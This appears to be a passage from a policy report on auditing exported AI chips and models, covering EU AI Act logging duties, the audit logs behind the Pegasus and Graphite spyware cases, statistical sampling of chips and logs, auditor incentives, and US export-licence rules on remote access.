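Governments also struggle to see where models go. SIPRI notes that models nearly always cross borders as intangible transfers, which export authorities can barely observe, so enforcement depends on specialised audits with digital forensics. Investigators need a reason to seize a server before they can examine it for a copy of the weights and traces of past jobs. If the health ministry buys an open-weight model under a contract, the attestation and both logs can cover the copy in Hall 2, but not one that the interior ministry downloads for itself.

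### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will soon require some of these systems, those it classes as "high-risk", to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras. Logs for these systems must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and who verified the result.

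These duties will not apply to the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. The December 2027 date covers biometrics, law enforcement and border management, while the date for AI in products under EU safety law is 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

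The Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market, even if they are established elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended text). It would not normally apply to a sale to a health ministry outside the Union. But a seller with European customers will have to develop logging for its high-risk products anyway, and could offer the same software elsewhere at little extra cost.

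Even inside the EU, a tool that only summarises records for doctors might fall outside the high-risk list, unless it counts as a medical device. Police face matching is on the list. So the strictest logging duties would apply to the use that the health ministry has promised to exclude, and only if the police admitted to it. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its logging articles don't require hash-chaining or a copy outside the operator's control, so a log could comply even if an administrator can rewrite it.

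### The audit logs of Pegasus and Graphite

The closest real test of such logs comes from spyware. A private company sells a powerful tool to a foreign state for a narrow set of purposes, and the state runs it in secret on its own servers. Israel also requires foreign buyers of Israeli spyware to provide an end-use declaration.

NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, describes its audit log in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023). The log records each operator's activities, including the identifiers of targeted devices, and the company says customers cannot alter, delete or bypass it. NSO had also added an "operator statement", in which the operator states the authorisation for each installation, the relevant law and the name of the approving authority. The company was still working out the requirements for certain types of customer.

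The operator statement is a small attestation for each use. An official who wants to spy on a journalist can falsely claim to suspect organised crime, but must also name the authority that approved the surveillance, and an investigator can ask that authority whether it did.

NSO cannot see in real time whom its customers target. It can read the audit log only during an investigation and with the customer's permission, although it may suspend a customer that refuses to cooperate. It therefore depends on outsiders to report misuse, and it wrote that the vast majority of recent allegations came from external sources such as the media and human-rights groups. Between January 2021 and the end of 2023, it received 39 reports, opened 19 investigations, and suspended or terminated six customers, losing $57 million in revenue. In some cases it could not determine whether misuse had occurred.

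Outsiders can't check any of this, because NSO Group doesn't name the customers or publish the logs. Its later reports give few details. According to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, a January 2026 article, the company reported three investigations for 2024: it cut off one customer, imposed measures such as training and monitoring on another, and gave no information about the third. The report for 2025 contained even fewer details.

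Intellexa, a rival company that sold the Predator spyware, apparently saw much more of what its customers did. Amnesty International's *“Intellexa Leaks” investigation provides further evidence of spyware threats to human rights* (2025) found that the company seems in some cases to have kept remote access to customers' logs, which let its staff see details of operations and of the people targeted. A seller with that access can detect abuse before a journalist reports it. But it can also ignore the abuse, and it can learn a foreign government's secrets, which gives buyers a good reason to refuse such access.

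The best-documented case of someone examining the logs comes from Italy. In January 2025, WhatsApp warned users, including Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, that spyware had targeted them. It identified the spyware as Graphite, made by the Israeli company Paragon Solutions. Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies both had contracts for Graphite that barred its use against journalists and human-rights activists.

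According to COPASIR, each operator logs in with a username and password, and the system stores records in two places on the customer's servers. A database holds the material taken from the target's phone, and a separate audit register records operations and every access to the system, including maintenance by Paragon. The customer can delete material from the database, but not entries from the audit register. Later in its report, COPASIR says the data cannot be deleted without the supplier, and it does not reconcile the two accounts. Paragon told the committee that it had no access to the data and did not know whom its customers targeted.

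On 7 May 2025, members of the committee visited both agencies, searched the database and the audit register for Cancellato's telephone number, and found no sign of interception. They also found no request or authorisation to spy on him in the archives of the intelligence services' coordinating department and of the prosecutor general in Rome. The committee concluded that the Italian services had not used Graphite against him.

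Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian digital-rights group, criticized this check in *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025), objecting that a missing "delete" button does not make a log unalterable. Someone with enough access to the agencies' servers could have changed it, and had more than three months after the first news reports to do so. The group argued that only an independent forensic analysis could establish the log's integrity. The committee's report mentions no such analysis and no outside copy of the register's hashes, so committee members largely had to trust what the system showed them.

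Paragon offered to help determine whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. Italian intelligence found a company audit of the system logs unacceptable, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening*. Paragon then announced that it had ended its Italian contracts because of the refusal, which The Record called an unprecedented disclosure from a spyware company. Unnamed Italian sources said the break was mutual. Paragon had a reputation to protect, but the agencies' objection was also understandable, because the audit register would have revealed their other targets to a foreign company.

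Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) reported that prosecutors confirmed in March 2026 that someone had hacked Cancellato's phone. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had been examining the phone for traces of Graphite. Its earlier analysis, *Graphite Caught*, had warned that finding no trace on an Android phone did not rule out a hack, because such phones keep only sporadic logs.

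The confirmation doesn't prove that the committee's search gave a false answer. The prosecutors found no evidence linking the hack to the domestic agency, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of ‘ethical spyware’* (2026). They also noted that the attacks on Cancellato and two activists all took place in the early hours of 14 December 2024 and may have been part of one campaign. A foreign customer of Paragon could be responsible, because COPASIR found that Graphite's contracts did not exclude Italian numbers. Someone could also have altered the register, or filed the operation under an identifier other than the telephone number the members searched for. An earlier copy of the register's hashes, held outside the agencies, could have ruled out alteration.

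The logs helped even less with the activists. The agencies admitted to surveillance of Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who work with a charity that rescues migrants at sea. They told the committee that this complied with the contract because they had targeted the two men over possible links to irregular immigration, not as human-rights activists. COPASIR accepted that the surveillance was lawful. Rijtano (2026) reports in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* that the activists dispute the justification. A perfect log would show that an operator had targeted Casarini's phone, but not whether the agency had targeted him as an activist. If the contract had excluded named people or the staff of rescue charities, an entry in the register could have shown a breach.

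The committee's dates are also hard to reconcile. It wrote that the operation covering Casarini ended in May 2024, but that the government authorised Graphite for that operation on 5 September 2024. It also found that the agencies could extract stored messages with the government's approval, without needing a prosecutor or judge. An operator could therefore name the approving authority correctly every time, and the log would show no fault even though the procedure lacked an independent check.

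Later attempts to learn more have produced little information. Violante (2026) reports in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* that Paragon has not answered the requests for assistance that Italian magistrates sent to Israel. When COPASIR looked into further suspected intrusions, the government official responsible for the services assured it that the services had followed the rules, according to Dagospia's *Chi ha spiato giornalisti, attivisti e manager utilizzando il software 'graphite'* (2026). In 2023 the European Parliament recommended that independent bodies get access to the data they need to investigate such abuses, but a member of its inquiry committee quoted by Rijtano says that nothing has been done since.

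### Finding the interior ministry's searches

The health ministry's log has one advantage over a spyware register because the permitted use is so narrow that a search for a suspect should look different from most medical work. The size of that difference depends on the method.

| What interior ministry staff do | Entries that would reveal it | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one suspect with a doctor's password | A patient whom that doctor is not treating | Hospital appointments, referrals and admissions |
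| Run 500 suspects through the summariser | One account, with hundreds of patients from many districts within hours | Nothing |
| Ask which patients fit a description | A search tool in place of the single-record fetch, and thousands of records touched | The list of approved tools |
| Match faces from street cameras with their own program | None | Chip-hours and electricity readings |
| Search summaries that they have already copied | Only the original requests or an export | Access to the interior ministry's machines |

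The doctor's password was the hardest case for the attestation to cover, but the coded patient numbers make it manageable. The hospitals' records office converts its appointment list into the codes used in the log, so the auditor can count the requests that match no appointment, referral or admission without learning any patient's name.

Some honest requests will fail to match, for example when a colleague asks for a second opinion by phone. If this happens with 3 per cent of requests, or 6,000 a day across the country, the auditor can't investigate them all, but she can compare accounts. Suppose a doctor requests 40 summaries a day for her own patients, and a detective uses her password to request five more. After 20 working days, there would be 900 requests on her account. The auditor would expect about 27 without a match and would find more than 100.

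A careful detective could spread his searches over 50 doctors' accounts, which would add only two unmatched requests to each in that time. Catching him requires the log to also record the workstation that sent each request. If he used one computer at a police station, the log would show 50 doctors from different hospitals apparently sharing it, which would be easy to find.

He could also ask a doctor to request the summary of a patient she is treating and give him the printed page. The log entry would be identical to the ones her requests create every morning.

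## Choosing who inspects, and how much to check

An inspector would have to question the doctor or open the police file to catch a detective who gets his summaries on paper. A foreign seller can do neither. An official from the health ministry's own country might do both and then keep quiet about the result. The choice of inspector therefore affects both what an inspection can find and whether anyone abroad will believe the findings.

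### Five possible inspectors

An inspector needs access to the building and its records, the skill to understand them, independence from the people a bad report would hurt, and the legal power to make someone answer. No candidate to inspect the health ministry's system has all four.

| Inspector | Access | Skill | Independence | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | What the contract grants | Knows its own equipment best | Weak, because it wants more orders | Can end support or sue |
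| The buyer's own regulator, such as a data-protection authority | Can enter, and may read patients' files | Good on privacy, often weak on AI chips | Depends on its distance from ministers | Can compel answers under local law |
| The exporting government | Needs the host government's consent | Good on smuggling, uneven on software | Independent of the buyer, but has diplomatic and intelligence interests | Can refuse future exports and punish those within its reach |
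| An accredited auditor | What the contract or licence grants | Can hire specialists | Depends on who chooses and pays it | None of its own |
| A joint or international body | What the states agree | Would have to build it up | Potentially the strongest | What the states agree |

The Graphite affair in Italy showed the limits of the first two inspectors. The intelligence services turned the spyware's maker away, and the parliamentary committee got in but had to trust what the system displayed. A data-protection authority could question the doctor who printed the page, so it is the best placed of the five to expose that breach. But the cabinet that includes the interior minister may have appointed the authority's director.

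No international body yet inspects exported AI systems. The usual template is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Avellar and Grunewald recall that the agency's early inspections followed a fixed routine at particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency later began to weigh everything it knew about a state's nuclear capabilities. An inspector who only counts the chips in Hall 2 would make the same early mistake if the police had copied the model to Hall 1.

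Splitting the work is probably the best arrangement for the health ministry. An accredited auditor would test the chips and the logs, the data-protection authority would handle patients' names and question doctors, and the exporting government would receive the findings and decide on penalties. If the auditor found 40 suspicious log entries, she could send their codes to the authority and ask for a written answer on each. The authority could still protect the police, but only by making a false written statement about particular requests.

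### What BIS can inspect itself

BIS is the obvious inspector for American exports, but it has few people for the job. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $235 million, and it requested $450 million for 2027 (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). A draft spending bill from November 2026 would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

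The head of BIS, Kessler, told a House committee in July that the enforcement unit had $122 million, 299 positions, and more cases and leads than its officials could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He wanted $301 million and 669 positions, with 65 enforcement officials abroad instead of 25. A year earlier, he had put the number of export control officers overseas at 12 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). The overseas force seems to be growing, though the 12 and the 25 may not count the same posts.

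BIS calls its inspections end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia* (2026) describes how they work. A specialist uses shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick out a risky shipment, and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then visits, looks for the goods and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" means there are signs of a breach, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check.

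BIS carried out 2,988 of these checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, about 1,500 a year across all the items it controls. Of the 676 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus, 544 received a favourable rating, 38 received an unfavourable one and 94 were unverified. BIS told the auditors that nearly 20 per cent had unfavourable outcomes, but that figure must include the unverified checks. BIS found signs of an actual breach in fewer than 6 per cent. That rate can't be applied to other exports, because BIS chose these shipments for their risk.

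BIS checks only a small share of exports after shipment. In fiscal year 2024 it made 174 such checks in China and Hong Kong, against about 1.79 million exports, or roughly one check per 10,000 exports, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). In its reply to the Russia audit, BIS objected that such comparisons are misleading because most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why 23 of the checks that BIS had planned for China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024 never took place, or why its managers learned of this only from the auditors.

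The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needed to check. BIS declined, saying a target would push staff to meet a number at the expense of thorough reviews. Quotas can have that effect, but without some such calculation, nobody can say how much reassurance a year of favourable ratings should give.

Giving the foreign government advance notice of an inspection is a particular problem in the health ministry's case, because the interior ministry is part of that government and could stop its night jobs until the American officer left. The officer would count 1,000 chips, find them idle at night and report a favourable result, unless he also read the records of earlier nights.

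### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald describe four ways to confirm by inspection that chips are still where they should be. They rate each on how hard it would be to evade and how much it would intrude on the buyer, and these ratings, like their others, are judgements.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High | High | Yes |
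| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Moderate, and only during installation | In a similar form |
| Video walkthrough that an auditor directs | Medium | Moderate | In a similar form |
| Random return of chips | High | Moderate | No |

Before an on-site visit, the buyer sends the inspector the licence, the end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a rack map and the names of the staff who will be present. The inspector compares a random sample of chips with the list, takes photographs that record the time and place, and writes up any discrepancies. Visits take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for cases where something already looks wrong.

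Fixed cameras can monitor a hall between visits. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to monitor nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled ones at missile-engine test stands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes tamper-evident camera feeds from data centres to confirm that declared chips remain on site. Software can now generate a convincing fake picture of a full hall in real time. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want each camera to prove its identity with a cryptographic certificate and to be in view of another camera, so that anyone who interferes with one appears on the other.

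In a walkthrough, the buyer's staff carry the camera and the auditor tells them where to go. She might ask them to open the third rack on the left, or to hold up a code she has just read out. Unpredictable instructions make a pre-recorded video useless, but staff still control what is outside the frame.

Under the fourth method, BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that each chip was genuine and send it back, and BIS could lend a replacement in the meantime. The test depends on the short deadline, because a chip on another continent would probably arrive late. A missed deadline would lead to an investigation. The embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognise a counterfeit, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest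 starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Like the signal-delay check, a return request would miss a chip that had only moved across town. All four ratings concern where chips are, not how they are used. A visit is the most adaptable of the four methods, because the inspector can also copy the usage records, compare them with the hashes she holds, and ask the administrator what was running on a given night.

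The ministry's attestation allows two days' notice, which is enough time to bring 20 chips back from across town. The auditor could remove most of that opportunity by starting a video walkthrough in the same hour she gives notice and not revealing her choice of racks until then.

### Replica servers in a warehouse

On-site visits earn a high rating only if the inspector tests more than labels. In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging three men with scheming to send American AI servers to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan, held senior posts at the US server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). The third man, Ting-Wei Sun, was an outside broker. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant. The details that follow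 are allegations.

According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. To deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, the defendants put thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. The manufacturer audited one rented warehouse in August 2025, and some of the same replicas were later displayed for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the replicas and their boxes. One defendant also posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection, according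 to Avellar and Grunewald.

An inspector of the health ministry's hall can take several precautions from this:

1. She chooses the serial numbers herself, from the seller's shipping records, after she arrives.
2. She has the staff switch on each chosen server and sends its chips a fresh random number to sign. A replica can't answer.
3. She examines labels and stickers for signs that someone has moved them.
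4. She checks the identity of everyone present against the list she received before the visit, and confirms it with their employers.
5. She asks why any server is still in its box. She can't test it there, and a buyer with an urgent need for computing has little reason to store it.

A larger sample would not have helped an inspector who read only the stickers, because every replica could carry a plausible one. The case also weakens the argument for relying on the seller. The manufacturer's compliance team carried out an audit, but two of the people accused of deceiving the team were senior staff at the company.

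### Accredited auditors and the question of who pays

Private inspectors could make up for BIS's staff shortage. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Aarne and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit for-profit audit firms and require importers of certain goods to hire one. They cite an estimate that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, and note that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

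Accounting firms and testing companies such as SGS and TÜV could apply to be auditors. Each firm would submit an audit plan to BIS for approval. The standard method would be a random visit at which the auditor counts the servers and examines a few closely, but firms could develop cheaper methods. Auditors would report signs of a violation to BIS, which could penalise a firm that failed to carry out its plan. BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or exempt buyers from needing a licence if they hired an auditor. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme.

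They estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, at a cost of only $2.5 million a year. That is about $3,000 an inspection, which might pay for counting servers but is unlikely to pay for a week of reading logs.

The estimate also assumes that auditors visit larger sites more often. If visits were proportional to the number of chips, auditors would visit the health ministry, which has 1,000 chips, about once every 14 months. A sale like this needs its own schedule and a larger fee. A fee of $100,000 a year would be only 0.4 per cent of the price of the chips, at $25,000 each.

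The harder problem is that the importer hires the auditor. A firm that reports the health ministry to BIS may lose the ministry as a client, along with other buyers who hear about the report. BIS could withdraw accreditation from a firm that misses breaches, but it would first have to discover those breaches.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy for this conflict. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured emissions on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

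Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed four things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than an honest set of measurements usually cost.
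- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more than the least accurate ones.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from finding more honest auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

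Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, though they had some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. It would be a mistake to expect the full result from the cheapest change alone, say random assignment. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

Much of the design would nevertheless suit AI exports. The health ministry could pay a fixed fee into a pool, and BIS could draw the auditor at random from a list that both governments had accepted before the sale. A second firm could repeat one visit in five. Chips and logs are easier to recheck than smokestack emissions, because a sealed log will be the same next month. BIS could also look for the pattern found in Gujarat, where auditors falsely reported readings just below the limit. The ministry has to explain any day on which the average exceeds 4.4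 chip-minutes per summary, so a long run of reports at 4.3 would be a reason to investigate. The bonus should reward agreement with the repeat visit, since a bonus for each breach would encourage auditors to invent breaches.

It is harder to infer from the experiment that better audits would change a buyer's behavior. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and it often imposed penalties when it had evidence. The factories presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive better evidence. A foreign auditor's report gives BIS no such power over a ministry. A state can also deceive auditors more easily than a factory owner, who had to fool one auditor and perhaps one engineer about a chimney. It can pressure witnesses and prepare the same false records for every firm that visits. The experiment is good evidence that payment and rechecking can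 make auditors more honest, but it gives much less reason to expect an honest auditor to find what a government has hidden.

### Checks that the buyer runs

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that buys advanced American chips, has proposed to do much of the checking itself. It has announced plans for an "assurance framework" that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It also plans to track computing use cryptographically, down to the tokens that models process. It hopes that other countries in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the AI supply chain, will copy the design.

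The chips would run inside what G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment, which includes access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and the separation of controlled workloads. G42 developed the environment with guidance from the American and Emirati governments. A company release in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* says the environment was approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines and will govern U.S.-licensed chips.

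A buyer sees its own systems every day, so it can collect far more data than a visiting inspector can. G42's framework may therefore become one of the most detailed sources of evidence on exported chips. But G42's announcement is only a statement of intent, with no results and no named independent auditor. G42 promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could range from direct access to the raw logs to an annual meeting. If the state data centre offered the health ministry's seller a similar dashboard, the seller should ask who could detect a false reading on it.

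People who rely on an audit need to know how thorough it was, because a ministry that had passed only a review of documents could truthfully say it had passed an audit. Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, depending on how much evidence they gather. In January 2026 a group led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a scale for audits of leading AI developers, with four "AI Assurance Levels" that run from a time-limited assessment to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A similar scale for the health ministry might begin with a review of documents, then add an announced visit, and then a surprise visit with samples that the auditor picks. The top level would add device attestation and log hashes sent directly to someone outside the country. A dashboard that only the buyer can check would belong near the bottom, however sophisticated its cryptography.

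### How many chips and how many log entries

If the chips are online, the auditor can challenge all 1,000 electronically. Physical inspection takes longer, so she will usually examine a sample. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 chips are missing and she looks for 150, chosen at random from the list. The chance that all 150 are present is the chance that the first is present, times the chance that the second is, and so on:

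980/1000 × 979/999 × … × 831/851 ≈ 0.037

She therefore has about a 96 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. The result depends heavily on how many are gone:

| Chips missing out of 1,000 | Chance of detection with 50 checked | With 150 checked | With 300 checked |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 23% | 56% | 83% |
| 20 | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |

Before the visit, the parties have to decide how large a loss matters. To be 95 per cent sure of noticing a single missing chip, the auditor would have to check that 950 of the 1,000 chips are there. It makes more sense to accept that she may overlook one missing chip, and to have her check enough to notice if 20 were missing.

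These figures apply only if the inspector recognises a missing chip when she reaches its place in the rack. If someone has put a replica there and she reads only the sticker, she has no chance of detecting the swap, however many chips she samples.

The arithmetic for logs is similar. If one entry in 1,000 shows misuse and the auditor reads 3,000 at random, the chance that she sees at least one improper entry is

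1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The sample size an auditor needs depends much more on the rate of misuse than on the length of the log. At a given rate of misuse, a sample of 3,000 works about as well on a year's 50 million entries as on one day's 200,000. But if the police send only 20 improper requests a day, or one in 10,000, the same sample has a 26 per cent chance of including one, and the auditor would need about 30,000 entries to get back to 95 per cent.

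She also has to recognise the improper entry. If she does so only half the time, her chance of finding at least one falls from 95 per cent to 78. In the ministry's log, about 3 per cent of honest requests match no appointment, so a sample of 3,000 would contain around 90 innocent mismatches and perhaps three improper requests that look just like them. Comparing accounts and workstations, as an auditor would to find the detective with 50 passwords, is a better way to catch a known kind of misuse. The random sample is useful mainly for finding misuse that nobody thought to search for. It also means the police can't be sure that any pattern of request will escape detection.

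If the auditor reads 3,000 entries, would recognise any misuse and finds none, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one entry in 1,000 is improper. In a log of 50 million entries a year, almost 50,000 could still be improper.

These calculations assume that the list of chips or the log is complete. *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), which discusses export compliance, says that "garbage in, garbage out" applies to audits of any kind. If the data centre's staff remove the 20 missing chips from the inventory, the auditor will sample from the remaining 980 and find every chip she asks for. If face matching never enters the summariser's log, she could read all 50 million entries without finding it. Before sampling, she should therefore take the list of chips from the seller's shipping records, and check the number of log entries against the model server's count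 and the chip-hours used.

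## Putting the safeguards into export licences and agreements between governments

The auditor needs legal authority to see the seller's shipping records, copy the model server's count and enter Hall 2. The health ministry's attestation gives her some of that authority, but the ministry made its promise to a private company. The seller's government can reinforce that promise with conditions on the export licence, with advance approval of the buyer as a validated end user (VEU), or with an agreement between the two governments. It can also reserve its loans and diplomatic help for sales that include the safeguards.

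### Which instrument can carry which duty

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Duties it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | The exporter, and the buyer once the exporter has passed the condition on | Named site, excluded users, notice of a change of use, regular reports | Available only where the sale needs a licence |
| VEU approval | The approved buyer, at named sites | Continuous records, chip counts, outside certification | Suits large buyers who expect to order again |
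| Agreement between governments | Both states | Right of entry, protection of patients' data, settlement of disputes | Slow to negotiate, and does not bind the seller |
| Condition of state finance or promotion | The borrower or the promoted seller | Audit reports before each payment | No hold over a buyer who can pay without help |

Under section 750.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, the exporter must tell the other parties in writing which licence conditions apply to them and, if the licence requires it, get their written acknowledgement. BIS could copy the main clauses of the health ministry's attestation into the licence and require both signatories to acknowledge them. If the ministry then broke its promise to the seller, it could also break US export law. The acknowledgement is worth the extra paperwork because American auditors found in 2004 that some buyers did not know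 their licence conditions.

If an overseas site turned an auditor away, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could only refuse to license the next shipment and penalise people within its jurisdiction. Only the host state can order the site to admit the auditor, so a right of entry belongs in an agreement between governments.

An exporting state that finances a sale has leverage over the buyer until it has paid out all the money. A public lender financing the health ministry's chips, which cost about $25 million, could therefore pay for 500 now and 500 next year, and ask for a clean audit report in between. The American AI Exports Program can already refer its chosen consortia for federal financing, but it has not made that help conditional on either safeguard.

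### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS can attach conditions to a sale only if the sale requires a licence, and the rule of 19 November 2026 changed which sales do. The rule also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rent them in a third country. The gap existed because BIS had held since January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

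The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It took effect immediately as an "interim final" rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

BIS kept most of its old position on cloud services and attached the control to the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS decides applications case by case. Morrison Foerster explains that a foreign manufacturer can't avoid the control by building the chips into its own servers, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with little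 American content does not apply.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, an exporter multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's published figures, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

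Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| The health ministry's chips | 15,000 | 801 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 |

TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work a tenant does with them. A tenant using 700 of the ministry's chips around the clock uses 16,800 chip-hours a day and stays below the threshold, at 10.5 million TPP. A tenant using all 1,000 chips for ten hours a night uses only 10,000 chip-hours but has access to 15 million TPP during those hours. Because the rule is about access to computing power, it would be risky for an operator to rely on the night tenant's average over the whole day, which is only about 6 million TPP.

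According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the state data centre rented a Chinese-owned company 600 chips in Hall 2 and another 300 at a linked site across the country, the combined total would be 13.5 million.

The rule is less clear about how to count two unrelated Chinese tenants with 450 chips each. In its explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. A cautious operator would add the two tenants' chips together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the counting method among the issues companies should consider commenting on.

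### Renting out the idle nights

The health ministry's 1,000 chips are idle from nine in the evening to seven in the morning. Suppose that a year after delivery, the data centre's director rents them all out during those hours to a local start-up whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The seller did nothing wrong when it shipped the chips, but the director now needs a licence from BIS, an agency he may never have dealt with, because the control also covers a change of use after delivery.

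Section 734.16 of the US export regulations counts a change of end use or end user within one country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the goods. The November rule requires the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to obtain a licence.

Unless the interior ministry is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, the director can lend it the same chips for police facial matching without a licence under the data centre control. BIS wrote the control to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models abroad, so it depends on who the customer is and how much computing the customer gets. A government that wants to keep a medical system away from the police has to add that condition itself.

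The rule's one exception does depend on use. Operators need no licence to provide computing for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks products for a web shop or videos for a social network. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese-owned video company could therefore rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia to choose clips for its viewers, but the operator would need a licence before the company trained an advanced language model on them.

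Both jobs run on the same hardware, and recommender systems increasingly use the same kind of neural network as language models, so the operator may not be able to tell them apart from chip readings. The operator would do better to have the tenant attest to the recommender's model versions and data sources, and to have an auditor compare them with the application's log. Use-case attestations and embedded auditability would perhaps fit most easily into current US law here, because the tenant's legal position already depends on a statement about use that someone should check.

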